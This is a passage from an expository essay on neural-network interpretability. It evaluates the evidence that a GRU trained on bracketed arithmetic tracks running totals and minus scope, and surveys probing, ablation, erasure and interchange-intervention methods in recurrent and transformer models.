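But the predictions changed smoothly, at every symbol, while the running total in this expression changes at only eight of the 33 steps. Hupkes and colleagues suggest a refined version of the cumulative strategy, in which the network takes in information more gradually.

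The prediction could also move at brackets simply because it is a weighted sum of all 15 units, some of which presumably respond to brackets and operators. Unless the weights cancel those responses exactly, the prediction will move whenever a bracket arrives. Gradual integration implies, more specifically, that the prediction keeps moving towards the new total for several symbols after each number. Averaging the predictions over many expressions, aligned at the arrival of a number, would show whether it does.

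The network receives each number only once, so to add it gradually, it would have to store the part not yet added in other units. It would also have to finish quickly, at least in left-branching expressions, because the GRU does well on them even though only two symbols separate one number from the next and a single bracket follows the last one.

### The misfit between left and right

The cumulative classifiers did very well on fully left-branching expressions and poorly on fully right-branching ones. If anything, the strategy as written suggests the opposite.

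The strategy needs its stack for the left-branching expression ( ( ( 3 - 1 ) + 5 ) - 4 ). When the bracket closes after the 1, the strategy has to restore the mode to plus, or it would subtract the 5. In the right-branching ( 3 - ( 1 + ( 5 - 4 ) ) ), all the brackets close after the last number, so the strategy never uses a mode retrieved from the stack. It only has to remember one sign and reverse it at every minus. If the stack were the main difficulty for the network, it should do better on right-branching expressions.

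Some of the gap comes from the scoring. Right-branching expressions have more steps where the total already includes many numbers, so the totals are more spread out. Always predicting 0 would give a mean squared error of 201 on L9R and 139 on L9L. Always answering "plus" for the mode is also right less often on L9R. These differences would make any classifier look somewhat worse on L9R, but they are too small to turn an excellent fit into a poor one.

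The GRU's own answers are also much worse on right-branching expressions, so the poor fit could reflect mistakes in carrying out the cumulative strategy rather than a different strategy. If the network followed the cumulative strategy but got a sign wrong early on, its hidden state would hold the wrong total, and a classifier that read this total perfectly would score badly against the correct one.

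To separate these possibilities, one could complete each partial expression with zeros and closing brackets and use the network's answer as the classifier's target. If the classifier's predictions matched those answers, the network would be keeping an incorrect running total. If they matched neither those answers nor the correct totals, the network would be storing the total in some other form or doing something else.

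Hupkes and colleagues left the mismatch unexplained in the journal article. A later refinement, in which the network needs a stack only for brackets that follow a minus, partly explains it.

### Weighing the two strategies

Both strategies predict the same values on left-branching expressions, so the excellent fit there can't show which one the network uses. On fully right-branching expressions, where the strategies differ most, the fit is poor. The case for the cumulative strategy is still stronger than these two results suggest. Fully left-branching expressions are very rare in the mixed L9 set, where the two results can differ at about two-thirds of the steps, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.52 comes mostly from expressions that separate the strategies.

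Part of the case against the recursive strategy is that a linear classifier, using the same 16 parameters at every depth, failed to decode the current bracket's value. But a recursive network might store that value in one group of units at the first level of nesting and in another group at the third, much as a stack uses a new slot for each item. A single classifier would then fail even though the value was linearly decodable at each level. Fitting a separate classifier for each depth would test this.

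The classifiers' success in reading the running total is stronger evidence, because they should not be able to read it from a network that uses the plain recursive strategy. They could, however, read it from a network that uses the hybrid strategy, which stores signed bracket values.

Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one, and that a fully recursive strategy with a stack of numbers appears unlikely. In the closing section of the same article, they call the strategy "very similar" to the cumulative one. The weaker wording suits the evidence better, given the smooth predictions and the misfit on right-branching expressions. Both published abstracts also use the plural "networks", although these scores come from a single GRU.

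### Intermediate values in transformers

Researchers have since studied the same question in transformers, which have less need for a running total. A GRU has to carry forward everything it will need from earlier numbers, whereas a transformer can attend to all of them at the end of a sum.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how far the language model Llama-3-8B relies on this. For about the first half of the layers, they replaced the state at each position with an average over prompts that had the same symbol there but different numbers elsewhere, which removed any trace of the other numbers. They then let only the last position draw information from the other positions, and only in two layers. On sums of the form A + B + C, this restricted model correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model got right. So the model doesn't need to store A +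 B at the position of B and add C later, which is roughly what the GRU does, though it could still compute A + B at the last position.

Two other studies looked for such values directly. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* tested LLaMA 3.2-3B on arithmetic expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operators. It applied the model's own output layer to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. This requires no trained classifier, so the arithmetic could not have been done by one. In 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly (63.6 per cent), the intermediate result was the model's top candidate at some point between layers 16 and 27.

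The same paper also fitted a linear probe, which predicted the intermediate result well at every layer after the first. This is weaker evidence, because a probe could score well by reading copies of the two digits, even if the model had never combined them. If each digit from 1 to 9 is equally likely, a weighted sum of two digits explains 88 per cent of the variance in their product and all of the variance in their sum.

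Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, studied TabPFN v2, a transformer that predicts missing values in a table from example rows. They gave it data that followed the rule z = a · b + c and trained linear probes to predict the product a · b. The probes' $R^2$ rose sharply at layer 6 and fell at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works out the product first and then adds c, following the mathematical order of operations.

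Their other results make this doubtful. At the position where the model forms its answer, linear probes could already decode both z and c at layer 5. The product is z - c, so a linear probe can recover it even if the model never computed it as a separate step. Gupta and colleagues also found that probes with hidden layers did worse, and took this as a sign that the product is encoded linearly. But these probes can also represent a linear solution, so their lower scores may only mean that they were harder to fit.

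Merin (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, but with much stricter controls. The model was Ouro-1.4B, a transformer that runs its layers up to four times, and the task was to solve word problems whose answer is a + b - c. Merin first calculated how well a probe could predict the last digit of a + b from separate copies of the inputs. A probe on the model's actual state, taken after the model had the first digit of a two-digit answer, was about 21 percentage points more accurate.

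Merin then changed the first step of the story to a subtraction, and the readable value changed from a + b to a - b. The effect was small, accounting for under 1 per cent of the variance left after removing the inputs and the answer. It is also consistent with either of two explanations: the model computed a + b on the way to the answer, or it computed the answer and added c back. No running total appeared before the model read c.

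This kind of control shows an advantage of the arithmetic language. When a task always adds the same two numbers, a linear probe can compute their sum from stored copies of the numbers. In L9 the signs vary between expressions, so an accurate running total means the network has already applied most of them.

The transformer studies also show that a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information being probed for. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers and tried to read the first digit of its answer just before it responded. A linear regression of the kind used for the GRU's results did poorly at every layer. Three other probes reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last layers, including one that decodes the digit as an angle on a circle. Those layers therefore contained the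 digit, but not as a quantity that rises steadily from 0 to 9.

Sun and colleagues' probes also read the correct digit more than 90 per cent of the time on a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. To check whether the probes were doing the addition, the researchers looked at layer 5, where probes could read the digits of both inputs with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Probes could read the correct answer only in much later layers, which suggests that the model did at least part of the addition.

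Merin found that an ordinary probe can miss even a digit copied from the question. Across four models, probes trained on a few dozen kinds of problem and applied at the last position of the prompt identified the digit only 12 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was present, with average accuracies of 79 per cent or more.

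A probe can also succeed when its target is only a rounded version of what the network stores. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Their probes could read the carry, the whole number passed from one column to the next. But the model's states also varied smoothly with a continuous quantity the researchers call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two columns add up to 151, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.51 and the carry is 1. Errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number, as expected if the model estimates it with some noise and then rounds down. The mode in the GRU is a similar target with only two values, and the network may also store something more graded.

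In large models, a high score may not single out one hypothesis. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that 1,445 of the 1,620 combinations tested in three language models (89 per cent) were decodable. The probes for different quantities relied on heavily overlapping parts of the models' states, partly because the quantities depend on the same digits. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) decoded intermediate values from a small transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.96 to 1.00. Some of these values were substantially decodable even before training, and the route Darade and Thorat traced to the output did not carry the intermediate values. The GRU's high score for the running total is more informative because the same kind of classifier largely failed to find the bracket value.

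## Refining the strategy: minus signs, single units and gates

The classifiers showed that the best GRU tracks the mode, but not how it computes the mode. The cumulative strategy uses a stack, which it needs most on left-branching expressions, yet the GRU does best on those expressions. In the 2020 thesis, Hupkes proposes another way to compute the mode that needs a stack only after a minus sign.

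### Two ways to compute the mode

In the original procedure, every opening bracket pushes the current mode onto the stack and every closing bracket pops one off. The alternative doesn't touch the stack until a bracket opens directly after a minus. From there until that bracket closes, it pushes and pops as the original does. In pseudocode, Hupkes's proposal amounts to this:

```
start      result = 0, mode = +, stack empty
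"("        if mode is - or the stack is not empty, push mode
")"        if the stack is empty, set mode = +
           otherwise, pop mode
"+"        leave mode as it is
"-"        reverse mode
number n   result = apply(mode, result, n)
```

When a bracket closes outside every minus scope, a procedure can set the mode to plus without looking anything up, because everything outside a minus scope counts positively. The two procedures therefore hold the same mode and running total after every symbol, so the earlier classifiers could not have distinguished them. They differ only in what they store. The table shows the depth of each stack after each number, for one left-branching and one right-branching expression from the thesis.

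| Expression | Stack in use | 1st number | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( ( ( ( 3 − 1 ) − −5 ) − 4 ) − 2 ) | at every bracket | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ( ( ( ( 3 − 1 ) − −5 ) − 4 ) − 2 ) | only after a minus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ( 3 + ( 4 − ( 5 + ( 1 + −3 ) ) ) ) | at every bracket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| ( 3 + ( 4 − ( 5 + ( 1 + −3 ) ) ) ) | only after a minus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

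The left-branching expression has four minus signs, but a number follows each of them, so the minus-only stack stays empty. The full stack holds four plus signs at the start. With nine numbers, the full stack reaches a depth of eight in both L9L and L9R. The minus-only stack stays at zero in L9L and reaches about six on average in L9R, if plus and minus are equally likely.

### Easy on the left, but why hard on the right?

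The new procedure explains well why left-branching expressions are easy. A network that follows it has nothing to store and only has to return to plus whenever a bracket closes.

It is less clear that the procedure explains why right-branching expressions are hard, because their answers never depend on a saved mode. More generally, a mode saved at a bracket that follows an operator never matters, because the surrounding bracket closes immediately after that one, before another number can arrive. The only saved modes that matter are those from brackets that open directly after another opening bracket. In ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), for example, the minus-only procedure saves a minus at each of the two inner opening brackets. It never uses the first, but it needs the second to get the sign of the 2 right.

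A network that stored only what it needed would therefore not need a stack for a right-branching expression. The minus-only stack can explain the difficulty only if the network also stores entries it will never use. That is possible, since a network has limited capacity and training doesn't necessarily find the most efficient solution.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve the stack, is that the network may make a mistake whenever it reverses the mode, and in a right-branching expression the wrong sign carries over to all the later numbers. In a left-branching expression, a mistake affects only one number, because the next closing bracket sets the mode back to plus, whatever it was before.

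These explanations make different predictions about L9R, where seven of the eight operators come before a bracket. If the first of the seven is a minus and the rest are pluses, the minus-only stack grows to seven entries but the mode reverses only once. If three pluses come first and four minuses follow, the stack grows to only four entries but the mode reverses four times. The first kind of expression should be harder if the problem is storage, and the second should be harder if the problem is reversing the mode. Right-branching expressions with only plus signs should be easy under both explanations, so neither would be enough if the GRU also did poorly on them.

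### Testing for minus scope

To use a stack only after a minus, a network has to know whether it is inside a minus scope and when it will leave. Hupkes turned these requirements into two new targets. The first, *minus scope1+*, is whether the network is inside the scope of at least one minus. The second, *close minus scope1+*, is the number of closing brackets still to come before it is outside all of them. For ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the values are:

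| Symbol | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |
| Inside a minus scope | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Brackets needed to leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The count in the last row is also the depth of the minus-only stack.

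Hupkes trained classifiers for both targets on the GRUs and the LSTMs, and found that nearly all the networks encode minus scope. The thesis plots the best and average accuracies from L1 to L9 on a scale that starts at 90 per cent. The classifiers also made very few errors when predicting the number of brackets. In further tests, Hupkes could read from the hidden states whether the network was inside two or more minus scopes.

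The scores on long expressions are the most informative. In L2, no bracket follows a minus, so the answer to the first question is always "no". If every way of bracketing is equally likely, "no" is right at 89 per cent of steps in L3 and about 55 per cent in L9. A score above 90 per cent is therefore much more impressive in L9 than in L3.

Minus scope is also a more interesting discovery than the running total, because a network can do the task without recording it. For example, the unfinished expressions `( 5 - ( 2 -` and `( 1 + ( 2 +` both have a running total of 3 and a mode of plus, and any continuation gives them the same answer. Only the first is inside a minus scope, but a network could discard this difference and still answer correctly. If a classifier can tell such pairs apart, the network has stored some information about how it reached the total. Hupkes's scores cover all expressions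 together, so they don't show how the classifiers did on these pairs. A low score on them would suggest that the networks store minus scope only when it affects the answer.

Hupkes concludes that the networks follow the cumulative strategy with a shortcut, using a stack only when a minus occurs. The evidence for minus scope is strong, but the evidence against the full stack is weaker, because a network that saved its mode at every bracket, in a separate unit each time, would also pass the first test. It would be inside a minus scope whenever at least one saved mode was a minus, and a linear classifier can detect that by adding up the units and applying a threshold.

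The bracket count is a better test. In the full-stack network, the count depends on which saved minus came first, and a weighted sum of separate units can't compute that in general. A low error in predicting the count is therefore evidence for the minus-only stack, though a network with a full stack might store the count separately.

A more direct test would be to predict the number of open brackets at steps outside every minus scope. A full stack grows with each of these brackets, while a minus-only stack stays the same. A low score would be evidence against the full stack, but a high score would not confirm it, because a network might respond to brackets without using them to find the mode.

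### Which units hold the information

The classifiers can also help locate information, since each has one weight per hidden unit. Hupkes plotted the weights for minus scope in the best GRU and the best LSTM. Several units had large weights, which made the information look spread out.

Hupkes then tested the classifier on each unit alone by setting all the other weights to zero. In both networks, one unit was enough to predict minus scope almost perfectly. Hupkes and colleagues had already suspected that unit 10 of the GRU might have this role after inspecting its activations by eye, but they had no way to measure it.

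A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose unit A equals 0.5 inside a minus scope and -0.5 outside it, plus one-twentieth of the last number read, and unit B equals just one-twentieth of the last number. Subtracting B from A leaves exactly 0.5 or -0.5, so the best classifier gives the two units equal and opposite weights. But B carries no information about minus scope, and A is almost sufficient by itself. A is positive inside the scope and negative outside it, except in the few cases where it is zero because the last number is -10 inside the scope or 10 outside it.

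Neuroscientists know this problem from decoding brain activity. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a linear decoder that distinguishes two kinds of stimulus using two voxels (small volumes in a brain scan). Only the first voxel responds differently to the two stimuli, but both contain the same noise. The decoder gives the second voxel a substantial negative weight to cancel the noise in the first.

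Conversely, a small weight doesn't mean that a voxel lacks information. When two voxels are about equally informative, the fitting procedure may use one and neglect the other. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that each weight depends on which other predictors are in the model and on any penalty that keeps the weights small.

The size of a weight also depends on how much its unit varies. A unit that varies by only 0.1 needs a weight of 10 to have the same effect as a unit that varies by 1 and has a weight of 1. And if a logistic classifier can separate the two classes almost perfectly, making all its weights larger often improves the fit, so large weights may just mean that the classes are easy to separate.

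Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether classifier weights are a good guide to the most informative units. They trained probes on multilingual BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer, for grammatical properties such as number and gender in nine languages. One method ranked the units by the size of their weights in a linear probe. Another ranked them by repeatedly adding the unit that most improved a different kind of probe, which assumes that each unit's values follow a bell curve.

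When Antverg and Belinkov gave the linear probe only a few units, it did better with units chosen by the other method than with the ones it had weighted most heavily. Its own ranking was better only for larger sets. They also found that a strong probe with randomly chosen units could beat a weak probe with supposedly ideal units, so a high score with a few units doesn't prove that the ranking was good.

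They note that finding the best set of units is computationally intractable in general, so researchers rely on rankings. But 15 units form only 32,767 non-empty sets, so a researcher could fit a new classifier to every set and wouldn't need a ranking.

Fitting new classifiers would also correct a weakness of the masking experiment. Masking removes 14 weights from a classifier whose remaining weight and threshold were fitted to work with them. A unit might perfectly distinguish the inside of a minus scope from the outside, yet have values that all fall on one side of the old threshold. The masked classifier would then give the same answer at every step, and the unit would look useless. A low score therefore doesn't show that a unit lacks the information, though the near-perfect scores are convincing.

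Hupkes suggests three reasons why several units might have large weights although one is enough: they could be traces of earlier attempts during training, they could make the network more robust, or the network's various functions could be related. All three attribute the pattern to the network, but the example with units A and B shows that it can also come from the classifier, which uses any unit that improves its fit. Neither the weights nor the masked scores show whether the network relies on the one good unit.

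### Reading the gates

The gates determine what happens to the information in the hidden state. In their conference summary, Hupkes and colleagues refer to a 2017 workshop paper for an analysis of the gates, and the thesis analyzes those of the best GRU. Hupkes trained separate classifiers on its 15 update gates and its 15 reset gates, with five targets: minus scope, the number of brackets needed to leave it, the mode, whether the mode should switch, and the running total.

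The classifiers predicted the two minus-scope variables from the gates much better than they predicted the mode, and could hardly predict the running total at all. The update gates gave better results than the reset gates for every target. Masking showed that no single gate predicted minus scope well, which differed from the result for the hidden state.

Hupkes had not expected the gates to hold the running total, since how a network should process the next symbol doesn't depend on the total so far. The low score fits this expectation, but it may also be partly due to the measure. The thesis reports accuracy for all five targets, which for a running total presumably means predicting the exact whole number. Even the classifier on the hidden state, with a typical error of at least 4, would predict the exact number at only about one step in ten. Correlation would compare the gates and the hidden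 state more fairly.

According to Hupkes, the gates' better scores for minus scope support the refined strategy, because a network following it would use minus scope to compute the mode. But timing could also lower the score for the mode. A GRU computes its gates from the current symbol and the old hidden state, whereas the target is the mode after the current symbol. When that symbol is a minus, the gates contain the old mode, but the classifier has to predict its opposite. For other symbols inside a bracket, the mode usually stays the same. A linear classifier can't apply both rules unless the gates combine the old mode with the symbol in a suitable way. Using the mode before the current symbol as the target would show how much of the gap comes from timing.

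The design of the GRU plausibly explains why many gates respond to minus scope. A hidden unit can influence every gate at the next step, so one unit can be enough to store a piece of information. But each gate controls only one hidden unit, so if several hidden units have to behave differently inside a minus scope, several gates have to respond to it.

The masked gate classifiers have one weight per gate, so they are presumably linear, and their scores may understate what the gates contain. Hupkes and colleagues warn about more complex classifiers because the network projects two-dimensional symbol vectors into a space with many more dimensions. A flexible classifier could exploit accidental patterns in that projection. An untrained GRU would again be a useful comparison, because its random gates project the symbols in a similar way.

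### Revising a hypothesis without fitting it to one network

Hupkes's refinement is a useful example of how to revise a strategy that fits only partly. The original strategy fitted poorly on only one kind of expression, which pointed to the part that was probably wrong. Hupkes replaced only that part, the stack for the mode, and kept the running total, which had fitted well. The new strategy gave the same answers but needed different information, which provided new targets for the diagnostic classifiers to predict.

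The last step, finding a target for which the old and new versions predict different scores, is incomplete. Hupkes tested for variables that the new version needs, but not for bracket depth, which only the old one needs. The thesis doesn't check whether the new version removes the original misfit on the left- and right-branching sets. It also leaves unexplained why the predicted totals change smoothly instead of jumping at each number, because the new procedure jumps at exactly the same steps as the old one.

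A revised hypothesis usually fits the network that inspired it better than the original did, because the researcher chose it for that reason. If someone keeps proposing variables for a single GRU, a linear classifier will eventually decode some of them accurately, whether or not they belong to the network's strategy. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly argue that the success of one model of the brain hardly constrains theory, so researchers need to test and compare many models.

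This risk is greater for some of the thesis's results than for others. The misfit came from one GRU, but Hupkes tested minus scope on the other GRUs and on the LSTMs, so this finding is unlikely to be a quirk of a single network. The masking results come from one network of each kind, and the gate results come from one GRU. Another GRU might store minus scope in several units or rely more on its reset gates.

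With 20 networks of each kind, a researcher could set some aside from the start, use the rest to develop the hypothesis, and write down the predicted scores before looking at the reserved networks. The test would still cover only networks with 15 units and the same kind of training data. Larger networks, or those trained on more right-branching expressions, might not need the shortcut.

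## Testing whether the network uses what the classifier finds

A value can be readable from a network's hidden state and still have no effect on its answer. Suppose someone adds a sixteenth hidden unit to the arithmetic GRU, and a separate program sets that unit to the value of the current bracket. The weights from this unit to the other units, the gates and the output layer are all zero. A diagnostic classifier would read the bracket value perfectly, which would seem to confirm the recursive strategy, yet the GRU would give the same answers as before. The classifier can't detect this because it receives only the hidden states, not the weights that determine how the network uses them.

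The same problem occurs in trained networks, though it is less clear-cut. For example, Ravichander and colleagues found useless tense information, and Darade and Thorat's transformer contained intermediate values that it apparently didn't use.

A network that computes sums accurately must use the running total and the mode in some form, because its answers depend on them, but it may not use the particular weighted sum of units that the classifier found. Its use of minus scope is more doubtful, since it could record minus scope without ever using it. Researchers can test for both uses with interventions, which change the network's activations.

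### Correcting a language model's hidden state

The Amsterdam group first did this with an LSTM language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. It was trained on English and had two layers of 650 units each. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how it makes a verb agree with its subject in number, as in "the boy near the cars greets". A noun like "cars", which stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor because it can draw the model towards the wrong verb form.

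The test set had 41 sentences from real text and nine nonsensical variants of each, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. The model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. It passed on 78.1 per cent of the real sentences and 70.7 per cent of the nonsensical ones.

Giulianelli and colleagues then trained ten diagnostic classifiers, one for each gate, memory cell and hidden state in each layer, to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. They trained them on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. The table shows the classifiers' percentage accuracy, averaged over all time steps, for sentences where the language model chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one.

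| Component | First layer, right verb | First layer, wrong verb | Second layer, right verb | Second layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74 | 57 | 90 | 62 |
| Memory cell | 76 | 58 | 91 | 65 |
| Forget gate | 69 | 55 | 86 | 61 |
| Input gate | 68 | 56 | 86 | 60 |
| Output gate | 69 | 56 | 87 | 60 |

Classifiers could read number most easily at the subject and the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each time step and tested it on data from all the other steps. Classifiers from the steps between subject and verb worked well on one another's data, but the one trained at the subject did poorly on later steps. The model therefore seems to store number in one form when it reads the subject and in another form soon afterwards. The classifiers for sums use the same weights at every step, so they could miss a value if the GRU changed its form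 like this.

In sentences that the model got wrong, the classifier was already less accurate at identifying number at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent. On a two-way question, that is worse than guessing, so the classifier was still detecting something in the states, most likely the number of the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude instead that the states no longer contained any information about number.

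The gap between right and wrong sentences suggests that the model uses what the classifiers read, but some sentences may simply be harder for both. So Giulianelli and colleagues intervened at the subject, where the trouble seemed to start. They stopped the model after it had read the subject, applied the classifiers to the hidden state and memory cell of each layer, and moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the classifiers' error. For a logistic classifier with the usual loss, the correction is

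$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

Here $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, $p$ is the classifier's estimated probability of plural, $w$ is its weight vector and $\eta$ is the step size, set to 0.5. Suppose the subject is plural, the classifier gives plural a probability of 0.3, and the squared length of $w$ is 4. The correction raises the probability to about 0.63. The model then processes the rest of the sentence without further correction.

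Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the real sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsensical ones. The classifiers also became more accurate at later steps, including those for the gates, which had not been edited. In the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had slightly preferred the wrong verb, scoring "suggest" at -5.70 and "suggests" at -5.75. After the correction, "suggest" scored -6.44 and "suggests" scored -5.69. If these scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, the correction roughly halved the probability of the wrong verb. The scores of the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed.

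This is evidence that the direction the classifier found affects the choice of verb, but the effect is smaller than the percentages suggest. On the 41 real sentences, the correction raised the number of correct answers from 32 to 35. On the 369 nonsensical sentences it added 18 correct answers, but these sentences are variants of the same 41 structures. In both sets, most of the model's errors remained after the correction.

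Giulianelli and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would have made the result more convincing. A random change of the same size should have no such effect, and a push towards the wrong number should make the model worse. The intervention requires someone to supply the correct number for each sentence, so it is useful mainly for testing the classifier, although they present it partly as a way to improve language models.

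The combination of methods has since become common. *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes* (Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2021) combines behavioural tests, diagnostic classifiers and causal interventions to study recurrent networks that form German plurals. The results suggest that the networks rely on features that also matter in rule-based accounts of German, and on some shortcuts.

### Removing single units

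In 2019 Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied the same English language model with a blunter method, ablation, which needs no classifier. They set each of the model's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested it on sentences built from fixed templates. Accuracy fell most when they removed either of two units in the second layer. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the loss was less than ten points.

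| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Without unit 776, the model could no longer keep track of a plural subject when a singular noun came between it and the verb, and without unit 988 it could no longer keep track of a singular subject when a plural noun did. The units' activations show how they carry the subject's number to the verb. The relevant unit's input gate opens at the subject, and the subject's number enters the memory cell. The forget gate keeps it there during the words that follow, and the output gate opens just before the verb.

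When the subject was close to the verb, removing any single unit, including these two, had little effect. The model still needs the subject's number to predict the verb in "the boy greets", so several units must store it redundantly. Ablating one unit at a time can't reveal such a group, and there are too many possible groups to test them all, since 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs alone. Lakretz and colleagues found a candidate group of ten units by looking for large weights in a diagnostic classifier. Classifier weights can be misleading, but ablation supported this choice. Removing the ten units made the model worse on these short-range sentences, whereas removing random groups of ten did not.

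When Hupkes later separated the template sentences into those the model got right and those it got wrong, the two long-distance units behaved almost identically in both. They stored the correct number even when the model chose the wrong verb. Other units may have caused these errors by supplying conflicting information. A unit that is important to the network in general can therefore hold the right value without determining the answer for a particular sentence.

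The choice of zero as a replacement value also affects the results. Suppose a unit is at 0.5 inside a minus scope and at -0.5 outside it. Setting it to zero puts it in a state that never occurs, rather than the state for being outside the scope, and errors might occur because that state is unfamiliar to the network. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe two alternatives. One replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which in this example could again be close to zero. The other replaces it with the same unit's activation on a different input.

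The last option would give a clear test of minus scope in the arithmetic GRU, where one unit was enough to predict it. In ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), which equals 12, the running total is 10 when the inner bracket closes after the 7. Under Hupkes's refined strategy, the network is inside a minus scope at that point, so it must return to subtracting. The minus before the 2 then reverses the mode, and the network adds 2. If, just before the inner bracket closed, a researcher set the unit to the value it has outside a minus scope, the network should return to adding, then subtract the 2 and output 8. The same edit should make no difference in a fully left-branching expression, where the unit already has that value.

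### Erasing what the classifier reads

Ablation works on units, but a value may be spread over many of them. Erasure instead removes the direction that a classifier uses. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the edited state is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

After this step, the classifier's weighted sum is zero for every expression, so it always gives the same answer. A new classifier might still predict the variable from another direction, so the researcher fits one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. If the network's performance then drops, the network presumably used the erased information.

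Elazar and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for BERT in 2021, called "amnesic probing". They found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much the model's performance dropped when they erased that property. A high probe score therefore should not be taken as a measure of the property's importance to the model.

But erasure can also damage information it wasn't meant to remove. Suppose a network stores the running total, divided by 100, in unit B and computes its answer from B alone. Unit A holds B's value plus 0.1 when the mode is plus, and B's value minus 0.1 when the mode is minus. With a total of 6 and a mode of plus, A is 0.16 and B is 0.06. The best classifier for the mode subtracts B from A, which cancels the total and leaves exactly 0.1 or -0.1.

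Erasing that direction makes both units 0.11. The network now reads a total of 11 instead of 6, and with a mode of minus it would read 1. Every total is wrong by 5, so someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the network used the mode stored in A, although it never did.

Removing the same number of random directions would show how much damage to expect from any loss of that size, but it wouldn't detect this problem, which comes from the overlap between two particular variables. A better check is whether classifiers can still read the variables that should have survived, using the weights they had before the erasure. Repeated erasure also removes a larger share of a small network's state. Each round removes one of the GRU's 15 dimensions, so five rounds remove a third of them, but would remove less than 1 per cent of BERT's 768.

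### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's state with the value that part takes on a different input. The network produces this value itself, though in another context, so the intervention avoids the artificial values that ablation and erasure introduce. The researcher can also predict the specific answer the network should give after the replacement, rather than only checking whether performance gets worse.

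Cirillo and colleagues tested a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced one internal module's output with its output for a vacuum cleaner. In the first block of the network, this raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the model's answer. The replacement had the same effect in the second and third blocks. The experiment locates information that distinguishes the two sounds, but it doesn't identify a variable, because the module's output could contain anything about the vacuum cleaner.

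To test for a variable, researchers need an explicit account of how the network's parts correspond to those of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, provide one. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing each one from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

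$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level system, the network, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level algorithm. An intervention $i$ changes something in the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that. This must hold for every intervention in the chosen set.

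The main illustration is a task from psychology in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs have the same relation, "same" or "different". One algorithm works out the relation in each pair and then compares the two. If a network implements this algorithm, some part of its state should encode the relation in the second pair. If that relation is "different" in one input and "same" in another, copying that part of the state from the second input into the first should reverse the answer. If the relation is "different" in both inputs, the same swap should leave the answer unchanged, even if the two inputs have no objects in common.

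Geiger and co-workers had earlier tried this on a network that had learned the task and generalised well. No group of hidden units corresponded to the algorithm's variables. The correspondence appeared after they rotated the axes of the hidden layer, so that each new axis was a weighted combination of units. A similar rotation may well be necessary for the arithmetic GRU. A diagnostic classifier's weights already define one such axis, so the value along it is a natural candidate for swapping.

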